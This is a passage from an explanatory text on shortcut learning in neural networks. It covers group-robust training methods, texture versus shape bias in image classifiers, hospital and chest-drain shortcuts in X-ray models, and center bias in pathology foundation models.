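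Group DRO requires a group label for every training example, so someone must know the shortcut and annotate it. The method can still help when the labels are somewhat wrong. In a hair-colour classification test, the team replaced the gender label with whether the person wore lipstick and added four irrelevant attributes, which made 64 groups. Worst-group accuracy was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% using the correct groups and 37.8% for ordinary training. Leaving a group out is riskier. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) proves that there is always at least one group for which, if it is omitted, either ordinary training already does as well as group DRO on the remaining groups, or some group DRO solution does worse than ordinary training on the omitted group.

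### Training twice

Just Train Twice trains an ordinary network, lists the training examples it gets wrong, and then trains a second network with each of those examples counted several times. The first network should rely on the shortcut, so its mistakes should be mostly minority examples.

Training of the first network has to stop at the right time. Sagawa and colleagues' fully trained network made no mistakes on the training set, so its list would be empty. After one pass through the training set, it got only 7.1% of its worst training group right, so the list would have contained nearly all of that group. The list also collects mislabelled images, which are as hard to tell from minority examples here as they were with the stars and moons. Hill and colleagues note that Waterbirds is known to have some wrong labels.

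Someone must therefore choose when to stop and how much extra weight to give the mistakes. The original method used the settings with the highest worst-group accuracy on a validation set, which requires group labels for that set. It reached 86.7% on Waterbirds and 81.1% on hair colour. Gourabathina and colleagues reran it with settings chosen without group labels and got 71.2% and 48.3%. Ordinary training scored 69.1% and 57.6% in the same comparison, so training twice did worse than ordinary training on hair colour. Puli and colleagues had found a similar drop when they compared the method with margin control.

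### Looking for what stays the same

Invariant risk minimisation, which Arjovsky and colleagues introduced in 2019, uses a different kind of prior knowledge. It requires training data from several environments, such as different places or years, in which the strength of the shortcut differs. The method looks for a representation for which the same last layer is optimal in every environment.

The best weight on a shortcut feature changes when the feature is more reliable in one environment than in another. Suppose the background matches the bird 95% of the time in one environment and 80% in another. With equal numbers of waterbirds and landbirds, the best score for a water background alone is the logarithm of the odds that the bird is a waterbird. This is log(0.95/0.05) = 2.9 in the first environment and log(0.80/0.20) = 1.4 in the second, so no single weight on the background is best in both.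 A feature of the bird itself can have the same weight in every environment if it is equally reliable in all of them.

The usual version of the method works as follows:

1. Compute the average loss separately for each environment.
2. Imagine multiplying all the network's scores by a number that is currently 1, and calculate how fast each environment's loss would change if that number changed.
3. Square these rates of change, add them to the losses as a penalty, and take a gradient step on the total.

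If making the scores larger or smaller would lower the loss in an environment, the loss's rate of change with the scale of the scores is not zero and the penalty is positive. The method doesn't require anyone to name the shortcut, but the environments must differ in how strong it is. If the background matched 95% of the time in all of them, it would look invariant. The penalty is also close to zero for a network that memorises its training data, since its loss is close to zero in every environment and hardly changes with the scale of the scores.

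Later results are inconsistent. Gourabathina and colleagues tested the method on several datasets with only some of the relevant groups known. On toxic comments, with one demographic identity known, worst-group accuracy was 67.0%, compared with 48.0% for ordinary training. On a registry of heart patients, with age known, the method did worse than ordinary training, with a worst-group accuracy of 44.8% compared with 91.1%.

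### The price of not knowing the shortcut

The next table compares worst-group accuracy for the other methods. The first two result columns come from Kirichenko and colleagues, who collected figures for methods that could use group labels. The last two come from Gourabathina and colleagues, who reran the methods without group labels.

| Method | Where it normally needs group labels | Waterbirds | Hair colour | Waterbirds, no labels | Hair colour, no labels |
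|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Nowhere | 74.9% | 46.9% | 69.1% | 57.6% |
| Just Train Twice | Validation set | 86.7% | 81.1% | 71.2% | 48.3% |
| Group DRO | Training and validation sets | 91.4% | 88.9% | – | – |
| Last-layer retraining | Validation set | 92.9% | 88.3% | 89.0% | 73.7% |

Ordinary training uses no group labels in either comparison, so the differences in its row show how much results vary between laboratories and settings. Because of this variation, a gap of two or three points between methods means little.

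Without labels, last-layer retraining kept most of its lead over ordinary training on Waterbirds, but on hair colour the lead shrank from 41 points to 16. Its Waterbirds result may be partly due to the validation set, in which Sagawa and colleagues had already removed the correlation between bird and background. Anyone who trains on that set benefits from their knowledge of the shortcut, even without labels. A team that held out a random part of its own data would not have this advantage.

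Gourabathina and colleagues' own method is meant to work without this knowledge. It finds held-out examples where an ordinary network gives the right label a low probability, and identifies the few directions in the representation along which those examples vary most. It then corrects the last layer only in those directions. Without group labels, it reached 90.1% on Waterbirds and 82.8% on hair colour. The method relies on the assumption that these low-probability examples are the ones the shortcut harms, which can fail when some labels are wrong. It also cannot recover a core feature that the representation lacks.

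### Larger image models

Larger models with more pretraining rely on backgrounds less, but the background still affects them. Izmailov and colleagues fine-tuned 78 models on Waterbirds. One of the best was a large convolutional network, ConvNext, pretrained on ImageNet22k, a bigger version of ImageNet. Its worst-group accuracy was 88.9% with ordinary training and 97.2% after last-layer retraining, so the original last layer gave the background too much weight. Many other models had a worst-group accuracy of about 20%, whatever their average accuracy. A vision transformer had earlier reached 89.3%, and Izmailov's team found no general difference between transformers and convolutional networks.

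On hair colour, scale helped less. No model exceeded 51% worst-group accuracy with ordinary training, although the large ConvNext reached 92.2% after retraining.

Kirichenko and colleagues also tested an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 on photographs from nine broad object classes. With its last layer fitted to the original photographs, the model correctly classified 92% of objects on a black background and 86% on random backgrounds from other pictures. Retraining the last layer on images with shuffled backgrounds narrowed this gap but slightly reduced accuracy on the original photographs, where the background helps to identify the object.

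These experiments date from 2022. Hill and colleagues (2025) and Gourabathina and colleagues (2026) still used a ResNet-50 for their image benchmarks, so their results do not show how much the largest current image models rely on backgrounds.

### How representative Waterbirds is

Waterbirds is a poor test of whether a training method teaches a network better features. The large ConvNext reached 94% worst-group accuracy with only a new last layer, and further training on Waterbirds changed this to 94.3%. ImageNet22k includes many of the same bird species as classes. Izmailov and colleagues therefore advise against using Waterbirds as the primary measure of feature learning, especially with large-scale pretraining.

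Hill and colleagues point out that, of the four standard benchmarks they used, this dataset is the only one whose held-out data have a different distribution from the training data. Its backgrounds also fall into two distinct kinds, and the pasted birds have no natural relation to the scenes behind them, such as matching light or a reflection in the water.

In one benchmark of satellite photographs, a network must identify the use of a piece of land or a building from 62 options, and its score is its accuracy in the region of the world where it does worst. The training pictures are also older than the test pictures. Izmailov and colleagues' best result was 50.6%, up from the previous record of 47.6%. This is not directly comparable with 97.2% on Waterbirds, because the task is harder in general. Another difficulty is that ImageNet contains little that resembles a satellite picture, so the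 network has to learn the core features from the biased data itself. Camera traps pose a similar problem, because a new location changes the light and viewpoint as well as the background, and nobody has a balanced set of pictures from a place where the camera has not yet been.

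## Texture and shape in image classifiers

Even on a blank background, a photograph of a cat contains several features that indicate the label, including the outline of the body and the texture of the fur. They agree in ordinary photographs, so test accuracy can't reveal which one a network uses. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made pictures in which they disagree, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. (CNN is short for convolutional neural network.)

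### Cats with elephant skin

The team collected 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 categories, and 48 pictures of textures, three for each category. The texture pictures showed a patch of skin or fur for an animal, and many bottles together for the bottle category. The team kept only pictures that all four networks in the study classified correctly.

They combined the two kinds of picture by style transfer, which adjusts the pixels of an image until a trained network responds to it in a particular way. At each position, the responses must be close in Euclidean distance to those for the object photograph, which preserves the outline. They must also have nearly the same Gram matrix as the responses to the texture picture:

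G_ij = F_i(1)F_j(1) + … + F_i(P)F_j(P),

where F_i(p) is the response of filter i at position p, and P is the number of positions. Each entry is the dot product of two filters' responses. It measures how strongly two patterns occur together, wherever in the picture that happens.

This produced 1,280 cue-conflict images, five for each pairing of a shape with a texture. The analysis left out the 80 in which both came from the same category. Ten people saw each image for a fifth of a second and then clicked on one of 16 category icons. The researchers told them that there was no right or wrong answer. The result is a score called shape bias:

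shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers).

People had a shape bias of 95.9%. The networks, all trained on ImageNet, scored 42.9% (AlexNet), 31.2% (GoogLeNet), 22.1% (ResNet-50) and 17.2% (VGG-16).

The shape bias score ignores answers that match neither the shape nor the texture. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that an ordinary ResNet-50 named the texture in 48.4% of the images and the shape in 11.7%. The remaining answers, about 40%, did not affect its shape bias of 19.5%.

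Geirhos and colleagues then gave every ImageNet picture the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the label. A ResNet-50 trained on these restyled pictures had a shape bias of 81%, and its top five predictions included the right label for 82.6% of ordinary ImageNet pictures. A ResNet-50 trained on ordinary pictures scored only 16.4% on the same measure when tested on the restyled ones. The architecture can therefore learn shape, and Geirhos and colleagues suggest that ordinary networks use texture as a shortcut because it is enough to classify ImageNet pictures.

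### Why ImageNet training favours texture

In *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, Brendel and Bethge (2019) tested how well a network can classify images using only small details. Their BagNet is a modified ResNet-50 that uses small patches of an image and ignores how they are arranged. The table gives the top-five accuracy that Geirhos and colleagues measured for networks trained and tested on the same kind of image.

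| Network | Largest patch | Ordinary pictures | Restyled pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Not restricted | 92.9% | 79.0% |
| BagNet | 33 × 33 pixels | 86.4% | 48.9% |
| BagNet | 17 × 17 pixels | 80.3% | 29.3% |
| BagNet | 9 × 9 pixels | 70.0% | 10.0% |

Letting a network see regions larger than 33 by 33 pixels raises its accuracy by only 6.5 percentage points on ordinary pictures, but by 30 points on restyled ones. A network can therefore do well on an i.i.d. ImageNet test without learning much about how the parts of an object fit together.

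Hermann, Chen and Kornblith tested whether convolutional networks find shape harder to learn than texture. They trained networks from scratch on pictures with conflicting cues, using either the shape or the texture as the label. In one set, each picture was a large letter made of small copies of another letter, so the two cues differed only in scale. Networks learned to identify the large letter at least as accurately as the small ones. Replacing convolution with attention, the mechanism transformers use, made little difference to the shape bias on ImageNet, which was 20.2% with attention and 23.2% with convolution.

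How pictures were cropped during training mattered more. Standard training enlarges a random part of each picture, sometimes as little as 8% of the picture's area. Such a crop may show only fur, which makes shape a less reliable feature in the training data. With crops from the centre instead, ResNet-50's shape bias rose from 19.5% to 28.4%. Combining larger crops with colour distortion, blur, noise and longer training raised it to 62.2%, but ImageNet accuracy fell from 76.6% to 71.1%.

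As with the birds on the wrong background, the representation still contained the neglected feature, in this case shape. A linear classifier could identify the shape in a cue-conflict image from the output of ResNet-50's last convolutional layer with 66.2% accuracy, compared with 6.25% for guessing. Accuracy was lower after the next step, which averages over positions. This averaging helped with the scattered stars and moons, but it loses the arrangement of an object's parts.

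### Shortcuts made of frequencies

Any picture is a sum of wave patterns. Low frequencies make up the broad areas of light and dark, and high frequencies make up fine detail. In *What do neural networks learn in image classification?*, Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023) built four artificial datasets in which one class contained frequencies from a single band. Networks learned that class first whether its band was the lowest or the highest.

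Squared Euclidean distance can also be written as a sum over frequencies, and in natural photographs low frequencies contribute most of it. Networks don't always learn low frequencies first, as they would if only the size of a feature mattered. How much a feature differs between classes seems to matter more than its size, which fits the earlier rule of thumb about the distance between class centres.

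The team then looked for frequency shortcuts in a ten-class subset of ImageNet:

1. Remove one frequency from all pictures of a class and record how much the network's loss rises.
2. Repeat this for every frequency, and keep the 5% whose removal does the most harm.
3. Filter all the test pictures, from every class, so that only those frequencies remain.
4. Count how many pictures the network assigns to the class, rightly or wrongly.

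When a ResNet18 was given only the image frequencies associated with zebras, which mostly carry the stripes, it still recognised 80% of zebras but also labelled 12% of the other pictures "zebra". Training on restyled pictures removed this shortcut but created another. Given only the frequencies associated with Siamese cats, which now carried shape, the retrained network recognised 98% of the cats but also labelled 55% of the other pictures "Siamese cat". Shape can therefore be a shortcut too, so a higher shape bias doesn't guarantee that a network has stopped using shortcuts.

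Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025), in *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?*, found frequency shortcuts in both convolutional networks and transformers trained on the full ImageNet. These shortcuts helped the models on out-of-distribution tests that kept most of the texture but hurt them on tests made of artistic renditions.

### Preference and dependence

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, argue that the original experiment measured only which cue a network chooses when texture and shape conflict. A network that chooses texture might still need shape to classify ordinary photographs. They also object that style transfer spreads the texture over the background, so it fills more of the picture than the shape does, and that the "texture" often includes colours and recognisable parts of objects. The icons that people clicked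 on were silhouettes, which may have encouraged them to answer by shape.

Their alternative weakens one feature at a time in ordinary photographs. They used 50 pictures from each of 16 categories and tested 20 people and a range of networks. They disrupted global shape by cutting each picture into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffling the tiles, and local shape by doing the same with a 6 × 6 grid. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges, and removed colour by converting the pictures to grey. The last four columns give the share of its original accuracy that each observer kept, next to the shape bias from 2018.

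| Observer | Shape bias, 2018 | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 22.1% | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | – | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| Vision transformer | – | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
| CLIP vision transformer | – | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

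The basic ResNet-50 lost far more accuracy when local shape was disrupted than when texture was reduced. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks rely mainly on local shape, and that better training reduces this reliance. CLIP, which is trained to match pictures with captions, came closest to people.

The two studies disagree less than their titles suggest. In both, the ordinary ResNet-50 made little use of an object's overall layout. The 6 × 6 shuffle also breaks up small details. In a picture 224 pixels wide, the 3 × 3 grid leaves about 44% of 33-pixel patches whole, but the 6 × 6 grid leaves only about 3%. A BagNet would probably fail on the 6 × 6 pictures too, so the large drop doesn't show whether a network recognises parts of objects or matches patches of fur.

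The drops are also hard to compare, because one operation may destroy more useful information than another. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to put them on one scale. They described each picture by a fixed set of measurements that involve no neural network, and calculated

J = (squared distances of class centres from the overall centre, weighted by class size) / (squared distances of pictures from their class centre).

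The damage done by an operation is 1 − J_altered / J_original, so if J falls from 4 to 3, the damage is 0.25. At equal damage, all five convolutional networks tested kept less accuracy after blurring than after a distortion of shape, which again suggests that they rely more on texture than on shape. Five vision transformers generally kept more accuracy than the convolutional networks after both operations.

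This doesn't settle the dispute either. Jiang and colleagues replaced the edge-preserving filter with an ordinary blur and the shuffling with a smooth warp, so the operations changed along with the scale. The blur also weakened edges considerably, so some of the lost accuracy may be due to lost shape information.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, found that people often couldn't identify the textures in the original images. Agreement between participants was 0.29 for texture and 0.73 for shape, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. With clearer pictures that showed only one cue at a time, ResNet-50's preference for texture fell from 0.77 to 0.49, almost an even balance between texture and shape. Half of the categories in the new test have a distinctive shape and half have a distinctive texture, so the balance partly reflects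 the choice of categories.

### Larger models and robustness

Large models choose shape more often than the networks of 2018. Djolonga, Mustafa and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters*, reported the closest match to people at the time. Vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, fall in between. Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024), in *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, measured shape biases between 52.9% and 73.8% when these models chose from a list of categories. Changing the prompt could move one model's score between about 49% and 72%. Even people told to name the texture and ignore the shape chose the shape about 70% of the time.

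Newer models still differ from people on related tests. In *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting*, Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues (2026) combined the low frequencies of one picture with the high frequencies of another. People named the low-frequency object 79.5% of the time, compared with 55.8% for Qwen3.5-9B and 44.1% for Gemma-4-12B. Explicitly asking Gemma for the low-frequency object raised its rate only to 56.5%.

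A high shape bias does not mean that a model processes shapes as wholes. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) tested 86 networks on objects built from the same parts in different arrangements. The networks' shape-versus-texture scores did not fully explain how well they told the arrangements apart.

Geirhos and colleagues hoped that relying more on shape would make networks more robust, and training on restyled pictures did help with most of the distortions they tested. But on a standard benchmark of 15 kinds of image corruption, the network trained only on restyled pictures had an error score of 77.3, slightly worse than the ordinary network's 76.7. Training on both restyled and ordinary pictures lowered the score to 69.3. Variety in the training data may explain this improvement better than shape bias does.

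Later comparisons gave similar results. *Clarifying Myths About the Relationship Between Shape Bias, Accuracy, and Robustness* (2024) found that networks with more shape bias were usually more robust to changes of style and less robust to noise. *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (2024) found that networks best resisted adversarial attacks, which are small changes designed to cause errors, when shape and texture were roughly balanced. Kim and colleagues also found that ImageNet accuracy rose with sensitivity to both shape and texture.

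*Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision* (2025) reports the most favourable recent result. Its training method imitated how sharpness, contrast and colour develop in infants' sight. The resulting models relied on shape more than any models reported before, and they resisted corruptions and attacks better. Since the training changed all three properties together, the robustness may not come from the use of shape.

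### Whether texture is a shortcut

Texture fails as a guide when the test images show drawings or sculptures, like any other shortcut. It is less clear whether texture is a shortcut in photographs, because fur is part of a cat, unlike the grass around a cow. Cue-conflict images can't settle this because they have no correct label. People's answers to them show how people recognise objects, but a designer may or may not want a classifier to work the same way.

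Which features a network should use depends on the task. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith point out that ImageNet includes many dog breeds of similar shape, which a network may have to tell apart by their coats. Burgert and colleagues found that networks trained on aerial and satellite pictures relied more on texture than those trained on everyday photographs, and that networks trained on medical images relied more on colour. Fields and residential areas have no characteristic outline, and colour can help diagnose disease in skin and tissue. Forcing these networks to use shape could make them perform worse.

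Even within a single class, it can be unclear whether relying on texture is a mistake. Wang and colleagues tested whether networks had learned the shape of a zebra by using drawings, sculptures and toys of horses. A ResNet18 labelled only 3% of these "zebra", which the researchers counted as a failure, but people also use stripes to tell zebras from horses. The same reliance on stripes was clearly a mistake when a network labelled a person in zebra-print clothes "zebra" with high confidence.

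## Chest X-rays and the hospital they came from

Knowing which hospital took an X-ray can help a classifier predict disease, because some hospitals see far more sick patients than others. But the hospital is clearly not part of what the classifier is meant to recognise. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues studied this in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), using 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the scans from Mount Sinai, 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% of those from Indiana University's network.

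The table shows the AUC of a convolutional network trained on chest X-rays from NIH, from Mount Sinai or from both. AUC is the probability that the network gives a random X-ray with pneumonia a higher score than a random one without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Training scans | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both together | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
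| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on scans from both hospitals scored 0.931 on the combined test set, but at each hospital separately it did about as well as the network trained there alone. The combined score is higher because it also reflects comparisons between scans from different hospitals. A rule that ignored the picture and ranked scans by their hospital's pneumonia rate scored 0.861 on the same test set. Pooling the data doesn't seem to have hurt performance in Indiana, though the estimates are rough because there were only 39 pneumonia cases there. The combined score could mislead someone into expecting 0.931 at a new hospital.

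A network trained to identify the hospital was right for 99.95% of NIH scans and 99.98% of Mount Sinai scans. One clue was the metal token that technicians place in the corner to mark left or right, but the network could identify the hospital without it. On average, 36 of the 49 regions of an NIH scan were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% confidence. The hospital also accounted for more of the variation between images than pneumonia did. This should make the hospital easier to learn, according to the earlier account of variance and distance.

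Using scans from a single hospital doesn't necessarily avoid the problem. At Mount Sinai, a network could tell portable scans taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department with 100% accuracy. The two departments had different scanners, and the pneumonia rate was 41.1% on the wards and 32.8% in the emergency department.

### How disease rates turn into predictions

Suppose hospitals A and B each supply 1,000 scans. At A, 300 patients have pneumonia, and at B only 20 do. The core feature is a shadow on the lung, which appears in 80% of scans with pneumonia and 20% of scans without it.

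| Scan | With pneumonia | Without pneumonia | Probability of pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A, shadow | 240 | 140 | 63.2% |
| Hospital A, no shadow | 60 | 560 | 9.7% |
| Hospital B, shadow | 16 | 196 | 7.5% |
| Hospital B, no shadow | 4 | 784 | 0.5% |

Training with cross-entropy pushes a network towards the probabilities in the last column. A scan from hospital A without a shadow then gets a higher score than a scan from hospital B with a shadow, because a shadow multiplies the odds of pneumonia by 16, while coming from A instead of B multiplies them by 21.

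Ranking these scans by shadow alone gives an AUC of 0.80, by hospital alone 0.76, and by both 0.89. The hospital adds information because the core feature, the shadow, is noisy, unlike the core feature in the toy data of Puli and colleagues. Surgical ink added information about skin lesions in the same way. A network that uses both features will therefore score higher than one that uses only the shadow on any test that pools new scans from A and B. When each hospital is tested separately, both networks have an AUC of 0.80, so the test still doesn't show that one of them relies on the hospital.

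Now suppose hospital C has two kinds of scanner, one producing images like A's and the other like B's, and each scans half of the sick patients and half of the healthy ones. The network's AUC there is 0.65, although a classifier using only the shadow would still score 0.80. External validation, which means testing on data from hospitals that supplied no training scans, can reveal this failure.

Zech and colleagues tested the mechanism by drawing 10,000 patients each from NIH and Mount Sinai and changing only how the pneumonia cases were split between them. When 5% of the patients from each hospital had pneumonia, the network scored 0.739 on new scans from the two hospitals and 0.732 on scans from Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, it scored 0.899 at those hospitals and 0.641 in Indiana. The gain at the training hospitals is clear, but the loss in Indiana is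 less certain because Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases. The confidence intervals of the two Indiana scores overlap.

### Adding scans from a second hospital

A common remedy for networks that fail at new hospitals is to collect data from more hospitals. Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested this in *When More is Less*, using four public collections of chest X-rays and nine diagnostic labels. They trained one network on scans from a single hospital and another on the same scans plus scans from a second hospital, then tested both networks on both hospitals. They measured accuracy separately for patients with and without the disease at each hospital.

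Adding data from the second hospital lowered worst-group accuracy in 47 of 108 comparisons, even though it made the training data more like the test data. In 37 of those 47, accuracy rose for the groups that a hospital-based rule would classify correctly and fell for the others. Measuring accuracy by group can reveal a fault that AUC misses. If the network in the invented example flags every scan with a probability above 50%, it finds 240 of the 300 cases at A and none of the 20 at B.

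Extra data almost always improved detection of an enlarged heart but often worsened detection of pneumonia. Compton and colleagues suggest that pneumonia is harder to see, so a network gains more from using the hospital as a clue. They also found that a network could tell the four collections apart with 73% accuracy from the central 8 × 8 pixels alone, compared with 25% for guessing.

Equalizing the two hospitals' disease rates by discarding scans of healthy patients improved 45 of the 47 failures, but only 33 of these then did better than training on one hospital. Balancing the groups worked well for birds on the wrong background, but it only partly solves the problem here.

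### COVID-19 and the source of the scan

Many early COVID-19 classifiers had a more extreme version of this problem, because their positive and negative scans came from different sources. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) recreated such a dataset in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, with 408 positive scans from websites and figures in scientific publications, and 112,120 negative scans from NIH. The source predicted the label perfectly, so there were no minority examples to give more weight to.

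Their networks did well on new scans from the same sources but lost half of their predictive performance on scans from the Valencia region of Spain. Networks trained on the Spanish scans also did much worse on the first dataset, although the Spanish positives and negatives came from the same region. Simpler models had the same problem. It also persisted when the team counted as positive only the scans in which a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, so differences in how the datasets defined the disease don't explain it.

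The team then used three methods to find out which parts of the image mattered:

1. **Saliency maps.** They gradually blended negative scans into the scan of interest and added up how much the change in each pixel affected the network's output. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also left and right markers, arrows from journal figures and the edges of the image.
2. **Generated images.** They trained other networks to make negative scans look positive and the reverse. These networks changed the lungs in medically plausible ways, but they also added or removed markers and changed the brightness of the borders. The classifiers reliably assigned the altered scans to the opposite class.
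3. **Edited scans.** They swapped the left and right markers between a positive and a negative scan. This raised the log-odds of COVID-19 for the negative scan by 13.85, which multiplies the odds by about a million. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top of the image raised the log-odds by 6.57. Among 1,000 random patches of the same size, no more than four had a larger effect in either test.

The edits are the most direct evidence because they show how changing one part of the image affects the prediction. But these figures come from individual scans, so they do not show how much the markers matter on average.

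A network that does well at a new hospital may still be using shortcuts. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex, and whether the X-rays had passed through the body from front to back or back to front, about as well at new hospitals as at the original ones. If COVID-19 is more common among men at both hospitals, a network can use sex as a shortcut and still do well at the new one. Some of the performance that the networks kept on the data from Spain may therefore also have come from shortcuts.

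Collecting scans more carefully can help avoid shortcuts. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* used classifiers that were each designed to detect one kind of shortcut. The paper found differences in sharpness and contrast between positive and negative scans in COVIDx, a popular public collection, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. DeGrave and colleagues had taken their Spanish positives from one of those three, BIMCV, and paired them with negatives from another collection. Carefully curated scans can therefore still produce a shortcut when combined with scans from elsewhere.

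### Treatments visible in the scan

Some shortcuts, such as chest drains, work at almost every hospital. In a pneumothorax, air leaks into the space between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors often treat it with a chest drain, a tube that is visible on an X-ray. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019) reports that most of the pneumothorax scans it studied show a drain, so those patients were already being treated. Patients without a drain are the ones who most need a diagnosis. According to Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, the 2019 study's network had an AUC of 0.940 on scans with drains and 0.770 on scans without.

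An external test would probably miss a network's reliance on chest drains, since other hospitals use them too. To find it, someone has to suspect the drains and label the scans that show one. Such labels can also help explain other failures. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) found that a network's accuracy on pneumothorax differed between men and women, but the difference was no longer significant once both sexes had drains equally often.

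Newer models still seem to use the drain. In *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025) tested six models trained similarly to CLIP, mostly by matching X-rays with reports. Five did better on pneumothorax scans with drains than on those without. The sixth was little better than chance at diagnosis in general.

Pedersen and colleagues found a much smaller gap for one of the five, MedCLIP, with an AUC of 0.840 on scans with drains and 0.812 on scans without. But they appear to have compared patients with drains only to each other, in which case the drain could not help separate the sick from the healthy. When they checked five standout images by eye, three labelled "no drain" contained one. The small gap is therefore weak evidence that MedCLIP ignores drains.

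### Age, sex and race

Networks can also infer a patient's age, sex and self-reported race from an X-ray, far more accurately than radiologists can. Sourget and colleagues tested how well simple classifiers could recover this information from the six models' representations. A small neural network recovered sex with AUCs between 0.86 and 0.97, and race with AUCs between 0.67 and 0.80. A classifier that used only the nearest neighbours in the representation recovered race with AUCs between 0.53 and 0.62. A representation can therefore contain information that has little effect on which scans are close together. The presence of such information also doesn't prove that a model uses it for diagnosis.

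Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, examined whether removing demographic information at one hospital also helps at others. They trained thousands of networks on scans from Boston. In ordinary networks, the rate of missed enlarged hearts differed by 20 percentage points between patients aged 18–40 and those aged 80–100. Networks that encoded more demographic information tended to have larger gaps between groups.

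Several methods closed the gap in Boston with little loss of overall performance. One was adversarial training, in which a second network learns to predict the patient's group from the first network's representation, while the first learns to make that prediction fail. But a small gap in Boston did not reliably mean a small gap elsewhere. Across 16 combinations of diagnosis and demographic attribute, the correlation between the gap in Boston and the gap elsewhere ranged from −0.50 to 0.98, and it was negative in five.

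The team got better results at other hospitals by choosing the networks whose representations contained the least information about the patient's group. Adversarial training also gave the smallest average gap there. Removing this information seems to carry over to other hospitals better than equalising the errors at one hospital. But removing it isn't always desirable, because some attributes directly affect the risk of disease, as sex does for breast cancer.

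An earlier study had similar success with a different shortcut. *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (2020) used adversarial training to make a network ignore the direction in which the X-rays passed through the body, and this improved its predictions at an outside hospital.

### Medical foundation models

A foundation model learns from a large and varied collection of data, and other teams then adapt its representations to their own tasks. In pathology, these models process images of stained tissue, whose colours depend on the laboratory and scanner. de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested ten of them on 2,000 small images covering five kinds of cancer and five medical centres. For each image, they found the 50 nearest neighbours by cosine distance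 and calculated

robustness index = (neighbours with the same cancer) / (neighbours from the same centre),

using totals over all images. If 30 of an image's neighbours share its cancer and 40 share its centre, its ratio is 0.75. Only one model, Virchow2, scored above 1, at 1.2. Phikon-v2 scored 0.74, lower than the 0.84 of the model it was meant to improve on.

Such distances can cause wrong diagnoses when a classifier relies on nearest neighbours. De Jong and colleagues examined images that this kind of classifier had assigned to the wrong cancer and the neighbours responsible. With Phikon-v2, the closest of these neighbours came from the same centre as the misclassified image more than 95% of the time, compared with 20% expected by chance.

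More training data helps, but it hasn't solved the problem. Kömen, de Jong and colleagues found robustness deficits in all 20 models they tested for *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology* (2026). *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.69 between robustness and the amount of training data. Standardising the stain colours and correcting the representations did not eliminate the drop in performance between centres.

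Fine-tuning models to ignore stains and scanners looks more promising. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) raised the average robustness index of ten models from 0.72 to 0.87 and improved their performance on other tasks. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (November 2026) reported gains for every model it tested, with scores approaching 0.9.

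Correcting a finished representation is less reliable. In *Do Center Biases Propagate?* (2026), Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues trained classifiers on data with increasingly strong links between centre and diagnosis, then tested them on data without the link. Accuracy generally fell as the link grew stronger. They also tried ComBat, a standard correction that removes differences between centres in the average and spread of each feature. It lowered their combined measure of accuracy and robustness in 34 of 48 cases.

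Brain scans pose a similar problem. *Dataset-Specific Encoding of Image Content Underlies Cross-Dataset Failure in Brain MRI* (2026) describes an attempt to delete the directions in a model's representation that identify the hospital. The attempt did not significantly improve the models' performance at new hospitals, and it made them worse at outlining structures in the scans because those directions also carried information about anatomy.

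## Language models that respond to wording instead of meaning

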